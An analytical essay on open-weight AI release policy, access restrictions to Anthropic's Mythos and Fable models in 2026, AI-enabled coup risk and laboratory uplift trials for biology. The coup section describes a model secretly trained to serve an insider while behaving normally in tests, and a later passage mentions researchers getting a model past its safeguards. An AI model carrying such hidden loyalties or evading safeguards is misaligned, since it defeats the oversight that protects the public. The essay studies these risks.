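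Defenders of computer networks need strong tools as well. A security team may want a model to analyse malicious code or attack the team's own systems, and a hosted model may refuse because the request looks criminal. With an open model, the team can change that behaviour and keep working if its internet connection fails. Vetted access to a hosted model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, could meet some of this need without giving attackers the same tools at the same time. But a small hospital is unlikely to be among the first to be vetted.

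### The baseline moves

A weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk can compound over several releases. Suppose each developer compares its new model with the riskiest one already available, and publishes if the new model adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk. If the initial risk is *R*, it could reach *R* × 1.1^*n* after *n* releases.

| Release | Added risk compared with the previous release | Added risk compared with the start |
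|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |

By the eighth release the risk has more than doubled, although every developer has truthfully reported a small increase. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows that comparing a new model only with existing open models can hide how well they all perform. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored about as well as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on a test of practical biology knowledge, so on this test it added little to what people could already download. But the best models, open and closed, all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises one developer's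 release decision as "based on a moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without comparable safety tests.

Companies can also lower their standards because a rival has. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that one company's decision could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at once. The total risk might then rise even if no model became more capable, since some harms grow with the number of users. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

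One answer is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models now available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommends that they do. Another answer is to limit the cumulative increase. The third release in the table would exceed a limit of 25 per cent above the starting point.

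A fixed baseline also has a problem, because withholding a model prevents very little harm if an equally capable one is already public. Comparison with existing models is therefore the right way to judge what a single release changes, while the fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has become too high. Developers could report both, but only a government or an agreement between developers could enforce a limit on the total.

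*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging an open release only by comparison with other available models, because nobody can recall published weights. The risk from a hosted model is temporary because its provider can withdraw it. A developer who cites that model to justify openly releasing an equally capable one makes the risk permanent.

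Righetti's wide ranges show that nobody can measure these risks to within 10 per cent, so a real limit would have to be cruder. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They recommend acting when tests show a lower level of capability in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. They also consider how well society can withstand an attack, so better defences could justify releasing a more capable model.

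### Government policy at the end of 2026

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but "refrain from immediately restricting the wide availability of open model weights", as quoted in the EA Crux Project's *Open Source Safety*. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which stressed the importance of open-weight AI, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny.

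President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for vetting the models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order specifies that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

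The White House's AI vetting scheme leaves out open-weight models, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that this could change if open-weight models make a breakthrough in capability. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October the administration had still not published the details. The exemption makes some sense as a judgement about marginal risk, since open models trail the best hosted ones. But because a company can't reverse an open-weight release, the exemption also means that the government reviews only the releases that can be reversed.

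The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical measures by companies to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Some members of Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing open release only for low-risk models. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

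The European Union's AI Act exempts open-weight models from certain duties, such as some of the required documentation, unless a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU completed in July 2025, advises developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release. For open models, the code emphasizes early safeguards and warnings to businesses that build on these models.

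China's main rules for generative AI, from 2023, also cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous capabilities. The national standards committee TC260 has since recommended that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

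## The case that restricting access concentrates power

Restricting access to a dangerous model leaves it with its developer and anyone with whom the developer or its government chooses to share it. Some critics fear those few people more than criminals with open models. A lone attacker might in the worst case kill millions, but a small group with far better AI than everyone else could take over a country, and the rest of the population might never be able to remove that group from power.

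### Why a coup needs helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how restricting access to AI might concentrate power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to collect taxes and technicians to keep the electricity on, and all of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

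Soldiers and officials can check a president's power by refusing illegal orders. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check, because a president could replace them with systems that obey the president rather than the law. The president would not have to announce a coup, since the government could defend each replacement as a way to save money. By the time the president gave an illegal order, few people would be in a position to refuse it.

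Someone senior at an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests, which would make its loyalty hard to notice. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so the model might pass this loyalty on to later ones. If the army then bought those models, that person would control part of the army without holding any office. That could be enough to seize power, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

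A small group could also gain a decisive advantage from models with no hidden loyalties, if nobody else had anything as good. It would have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers. A company might gain such a lead by using AI to speed up its own research, so that a small lead grew into a large one, and a government might do so by merging rival projects.

This scenario is hypothetical. Today's AI systems could not replace the people needed for a coup. They still fall short of a good employee at ordinary office work, and replacing an army would also require robots. Exclusive access depends on a lasting lead, and open-weight models are only months behind the public hosted ones, although outsiders can't measure how far ahead the laboratories' private models are.

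A dispute in 2026 shows how the power to refuse could move from many people to a few. Anthropic would not let the Department of Defense use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Each human analyst who carries out surveillance can object to it, but when a model does the work, the people who set its rules decide for every copy. They refused in this case, but a government that wants a different answer has to persuade only those few people or replace one supplier.

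Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to share access to the most powerful capabilities so that no single group has sole access, but they do not conclude that everybody should have the strongest models. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's own executives ask, and experts to check models for hidden loyalties.

### Spreading defences instead of control

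Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts top-down restrictions on technology more broadly. The news site Unchained quotes him complaining in 2023 that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His alternative is "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or democratic acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as better air filters, vaccines and software that a computer has proved free of certain flaws.

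Bostrom thought that a world where mass destruction is easy might need pervasive surveillance. If defenses such as air filters make most attacks fail, there is less reason to watch everybody. But installing filters in most public buildings could take years, and a dangerous model might arrive sooner.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, accepts that defence may not be ready. He would start with legal liability for harm, and if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same approval would cover every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down some machines while keeping their allies' running.

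Buterin's switch would still give its signatories enormous power, which they might use to extract concessions. But it would not let them choose who gets access, a choice that AI companies began to make in 2026.

### Who got Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the eleven outside partners that could use Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software. The public could not use it. Nine of the partners were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network supplier Cisco, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million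 in free usage.

Over the next six months, both the company and the US government changed who could use the strongest models.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more get it, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
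| 12 June | All customers lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then suspended everyone |
| 26 June | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies may use Mythos 5 | The US government |
| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 | The US government lifted its controls |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

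Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing by how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the organisations added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This test is sensible because fixing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But it also favours large suppliers over the many smaller organisations that have to defend their own networks. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. The company declined to name the new members (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026), so outsiders could not check how it had applied the test.

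The loudest complaints came from abroad. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* relayed a report that the 40 or so large technology companies with early access were all from the United States. In late April Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, told Reuters that banks needed access to Mythos to test which of their weaknesses it would find (Canepa, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). He urged European governments to ask "the company — or rather the United States" to share it, and warned that businesses could come to depend on help from states.

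The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was using Mythos and the Treasury had asked for it. When euro-area finance ministers discussed access to Mythos on 4 May, no European government had it (The Next Web, *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*). By the start of June, the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body to get access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

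Not every regulator wanted the model quickly. Switzerland's financial supervisor warned that giving banks broad access at once could itself be a systemic risk, because the flaws the model found might overwhelm the teams handling them. Unauthorised users also got into Mythos soon after its limited launch, which supported the White House's worry about security.

OpenAI built a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber that began on 7 May. The scheme has three levels of access, and users at higher levels get fewer refusals rather than a more capable model. In The Decoder's example, a user asks for code that exploits a known flaw. The public version refuses, the middle level writes the code, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs the attack against a test server. The launch partners included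 Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also in Glasswing from the start.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they would not sell to everyone. Giving some security firms an advantage is far from staging a coup, and the public got a model of the same class only nine weeks after Glasswing began. The hacking abilities stayed restricted for longer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is still available only to vetted organisations.

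### Access is not control

Supporters of wide release often describe it as "democratising AI". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people use the phrase for four different goals. Democratising use means that more people can use AI, and democratising development means that more people can help build or adapt it. Democratising profits means sharing out the money AI makes. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, such as whether to release a model.

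These goals can conflict. If a majority of citizens voted to keep a model restricted, its governance would become more democratic but its use would become less so. If a company published the weights against their wishes, the reverse would happen. Seger and colleagues think governance matters most, because a society can use it to settle conflicts between the other goals.

By this measure, Glasswing's growth from about 50 members to about 200 widened use of the model but left its governance almost unchanged, because the new members gained no vote on its rules or on who should join next. Open weights do more to widen development, since anyone with the skill and hardware can adapt the model. But one company usually decides whether to publish them, too, and the people who might suffer from misuse have no say.

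Who controls the company therefore matters as much as who gets an account. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it proposed five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Those shares carry one vote each. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will own a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so nobody can outvote them (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

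The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the company's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, despite its apparent role as a check on the founders. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

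*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quicker profits. It could also help the company keep a costly safeguard. Ordinary voting shares would not solve the problem Theurer raised, because they would move power from the founders to investors and still leave a German bank shut out of Mythos with no right to appeal.

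### Wide access with a monitor

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 suggests a way to avoid both dangers. The company could host the model, let almost everyone use it, and block only the harmful requests. Then no small group would keep the benefits to itself, and criminals would not get a copy without safeguards.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, so most people got nearly everything Mythos could do. Access was less equal for scientists, because at launch most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, and researchers who needed more had to wait for a separate vetted programme.

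The weakness of this solution is that it gives the company doing the monitoring power over everyone else. To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a staff member looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, but customers have to trust the company to keep these promises.

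Whoever monitors a model's use also decides what counts as misuse. Fable's filters screen for "distillation", in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says it does this because rivals in authoritarian countries could copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. Distillation is a real way around restrictions, but blocking it also protects Anthropic from competitors, and customers cannot tell how much each motive counts.

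A government can also take control of the monitor. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all customers that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

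The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without making the technique any less available.

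Access returned after 19 days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests, which affected users who had no part in the agreement between the company and the government. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Earlier access gives someone outside the company a chance to find its mistakes. But in a coup scenario, the head of a government is one of the people most likely to misuse exclusive access, so sharing with the executive branch is a poor substitute for sharing with a legislature, courts or independent auditors.

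Anthropic accepted in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. The monitor would have less power if one organisation ran the model and another set the admission rules, published them and heard appeals. In October, Anthropic was still running its own verification programme.

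### When reducing one risk increases the other

The trade-off is sharpest when a developer publishes a model that helps attackers more than defenders. The developer gives up its exclusive access, but it also permanently gives the model to anyone who wants to use it to kill. Open weights also offer less protection against a powerful group than they seem to, because they do not spread computing power. A government with a large data centre could run many thousands of copies of a model when a citizen can barely run one.

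Preventing a monopoly does not require giving everyone a copy of the model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one user in ten million is intent on mass harm. If 20 organisations each let 1,000 people use a model, the expected number of such people among them is 0.002. Among a billion users it is 100. Sharing the model among 20 organisations could therefore end the monopoly while adding very little misuse. Almost all of the added misuse would come from extending access to a billion users. The real difference would be smaller, since vetted users tend to be more skilled and thieves would have more places to steal the model from.

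The 20 holders would also have to be independent of each other and of the developer. Glasswing's members were not independent, and they all lost Mythos 5 on the same day. Rival developers with models of similar strength offer better protection, and so would a legal right to access that neither a company nor a president could withdraw overnight.

Some measures reduce both the risk of misuse by individuals and the risk of concentrated power. Securing a model's weights keeps criminals from stealing them and insiders from taking a copy that no one monitors. Tests for hidden loyalties in a model could expose those planted by a foreign spy or by the company's own chief executive. Companies could also log and review how their staff, including the most senior, use unreleased models. Senior staff currently monitor users far more closely than anyone outside the company monitors senior staff. Fixing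 flaws in widely used software also helps, because the fix works equally well against a teenager, a criminal gang or a government.

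## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Amodei fears that a model could coach an ordinary person until they can do a virologist's work. Uplift trials can partly test this by giving novices a harmless version of the work. The results depend heavily on whether the novices work in a laboratory or on a computer.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in summer 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders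 and advised on the design but did not control it.

All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they worked with was harmless. They received only basic safety training. For each task they were given a goal and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

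Three of the tasks formed the core of the process: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did better at cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 per cent compared with 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

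### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished, so a little luck could have reversed the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point, and explains that so few people finished partly because each had to succeed at three tasks in a row.

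When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish, far more than did. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it was too small to show that they made no difference.

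Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is less convincing than one planned in advance, but another pattern supports it. They also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

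Even the top of that range is far below the elevenfold rise in the number of able science and engineering graduates that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier imagined.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. It was harder in others, because they could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while a patient attacker could take a year.

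### What forecasters expected

Most experts had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 per cent. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner, though the comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists.

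The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7 per cent. That is roughly double the original median, even though AI would have made success in the laboratory five times as likely, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

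The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent if someone repeated it in 2030. But they made these forecasts before anyone had looked closely at why the AI group failed.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

If the novices had good instructions but could not carry them out, better models may not help future novices much. Better models could help a lot if the instructions were wrong.

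In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for an explanation in the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations. Their team came from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. They concentrated on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, and a suitable method of joining them, before starting the lab work. A person can make both choices at a computer, so a language model should be most useful here.

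Under the original coding, almost everyone who asked for materials counted as having asked for the right ones. Few of them finished, which suggested that they had failed at the hands-on work. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only a few of which were right. The notebooks showed what people had used in their last attempt.

| People in the AI group who | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
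| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a method that could work | Not separated out | 29 |
| Completed the cloning task | 12 | 12 |
| **Success rate in the hands-on part** | **21%** | **Up to 41%** |

Nearly half of the people who seemed ready for the hands-on work therefore had a plan that could not succeed. The true success rate might be lower than 41 per cent, because some of those with bad plans would probably have failed with good ones too, and the 29 who got the plan right may have been more careful participants. The calculation covers only the AI group, so it helps to explain why these people failed but does not show that they did better than people who used the internet alone.

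Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the low uplift partly to the models' mistakes, some of which the original researchers had also noticed. The AI group sent in its first requests sooner but was no more likely to get them right, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but how much more is uncertain because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed to carry it out.

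### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The 17 failures are relevant to a long-running dispute over tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. People who doubt that AI helps make biological weapons often say that a chatbot cannot pass on this knowledge.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but usually have not. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical, such as a steady hand or a feel for the equipment. "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together. A model can supply weak tacit knowledge if enough experts have described it in the training data. It can explain a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it. Someone who works alone and in secret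 has no experienced colleagues to learn from, although a model might replace some of their advice.

Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think people overrate the barrier because they group easy and difficult skills together. They estimate that these skills take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
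| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Some argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, which many people have. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year, 7,500 students, some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

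However, those students generally had teachers and a working laboratory, so they are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor because it takes sterile technique and a trained eye. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

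Participants' opinions also suggest that text is of limited help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn a technique best by watching someone do it. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

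In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) agree with sceptics that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

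If AI made no difference, randomly splitting the same ten people would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two.

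The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An experienced technician would recognize the mistake, but a novice might spend half an hour looking for the button. The later model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

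Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, and worry less about statistical significance. That would work well for finding out which kind of tacit knowledge matters most, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release, which depends on how often novices succeed.

### The same models on a screen

Early computer-based studies found that AI provided little help. In 2024, RAND found no meaningful difference between attack plans people wrote with and without AI. That same year, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students and found only small gains, which could have been due to chance. The models used in these studies are now several generations old.

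*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. Its 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one coding task, with or without AI.

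Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' share of correct answers from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a practical virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent, though they had at most 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

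Differences in the tasks probably explain why this study and the Active Site trial had such different results. Better models cannot explain it, because both used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A test question describes a problem clearly, in an expert's words, and requires only a written answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for a model to diagnose, recognise a bad answer, and then carry out the steps in a good one.

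Novices using the models also did worse than the models alone, scoring 25 per cent on a molecular biology test compared with the models' 49 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think that some participants relied on the models too little. That suggests uplift could grow as people get used to the models, even if the models don't improve. But relying on the models more only helps when they are right, and they were often wrong in the cloning task.

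In one set of tasks, AI made no clear difference. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group scored 53 per cent. The organisers had given both groups the scientific paper that the task was based on. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result deserves less weight than the others. Still, it suggests that much of AI's value to a novice comes from finding the right source among thousands.

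### Testing the newest models

Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and most of the evidence about the newest ones comes from computer-based tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released in November. The model scored about 61 per cent on the practical virology test, about three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, while experts scored 21.6 per cent. It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a second test but worse on two others, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in its biological abilities.

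These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge, not what an ordinary user could get from it. SecureBio also found that an early version, with its separate filters switched off, refused only 2 per cent of requests for help getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. OpenAI corrected this before the launch, and the model then refused all of them.

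The Active Site trial makes a score of 61 per cent on the virology test less alarming than it would otherwise be. The test asks people to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment, which is close to the skill that Jia and colleagues think takes years to learn. But the models in the trial had already overtaken the experts on such tests, and almost all the novices who used them still failed. Now that models beat experts on most biology tests, a higher score is a poor guide to how much further a beginner would get.

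Only another laboratory trial could show that, and such trials are slow. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the Active Site researchers notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise. The leading biology tests cost a similar amount, so the main obstacle is a shortage of people who know how to run a trial.

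METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than the quick tests had suggested, its developer could tighten the safeguards, but only if the model was hosted.

### What AI does for trained biologists

People who already know some biology might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer, ask a useful follow-up question and carry out the instructions. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why other studies have found that AI helps trained researchers, although it helped the novices in their own trial very little.

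Either novices or trained biologists could account for more of the risk that AI adds. If AI makes novices with a 6.6 per cent chance of success 1.42 times as likely to succeed, about three more in every hundred will succeed. Righetti assumed a much larger gain for trained biologists, but far more people are untrained.

Both laboratory trials tested novices. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Companies have tested trained people on written tasks instead of laboratory work.

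For the system card (safety report) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Each had 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
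| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
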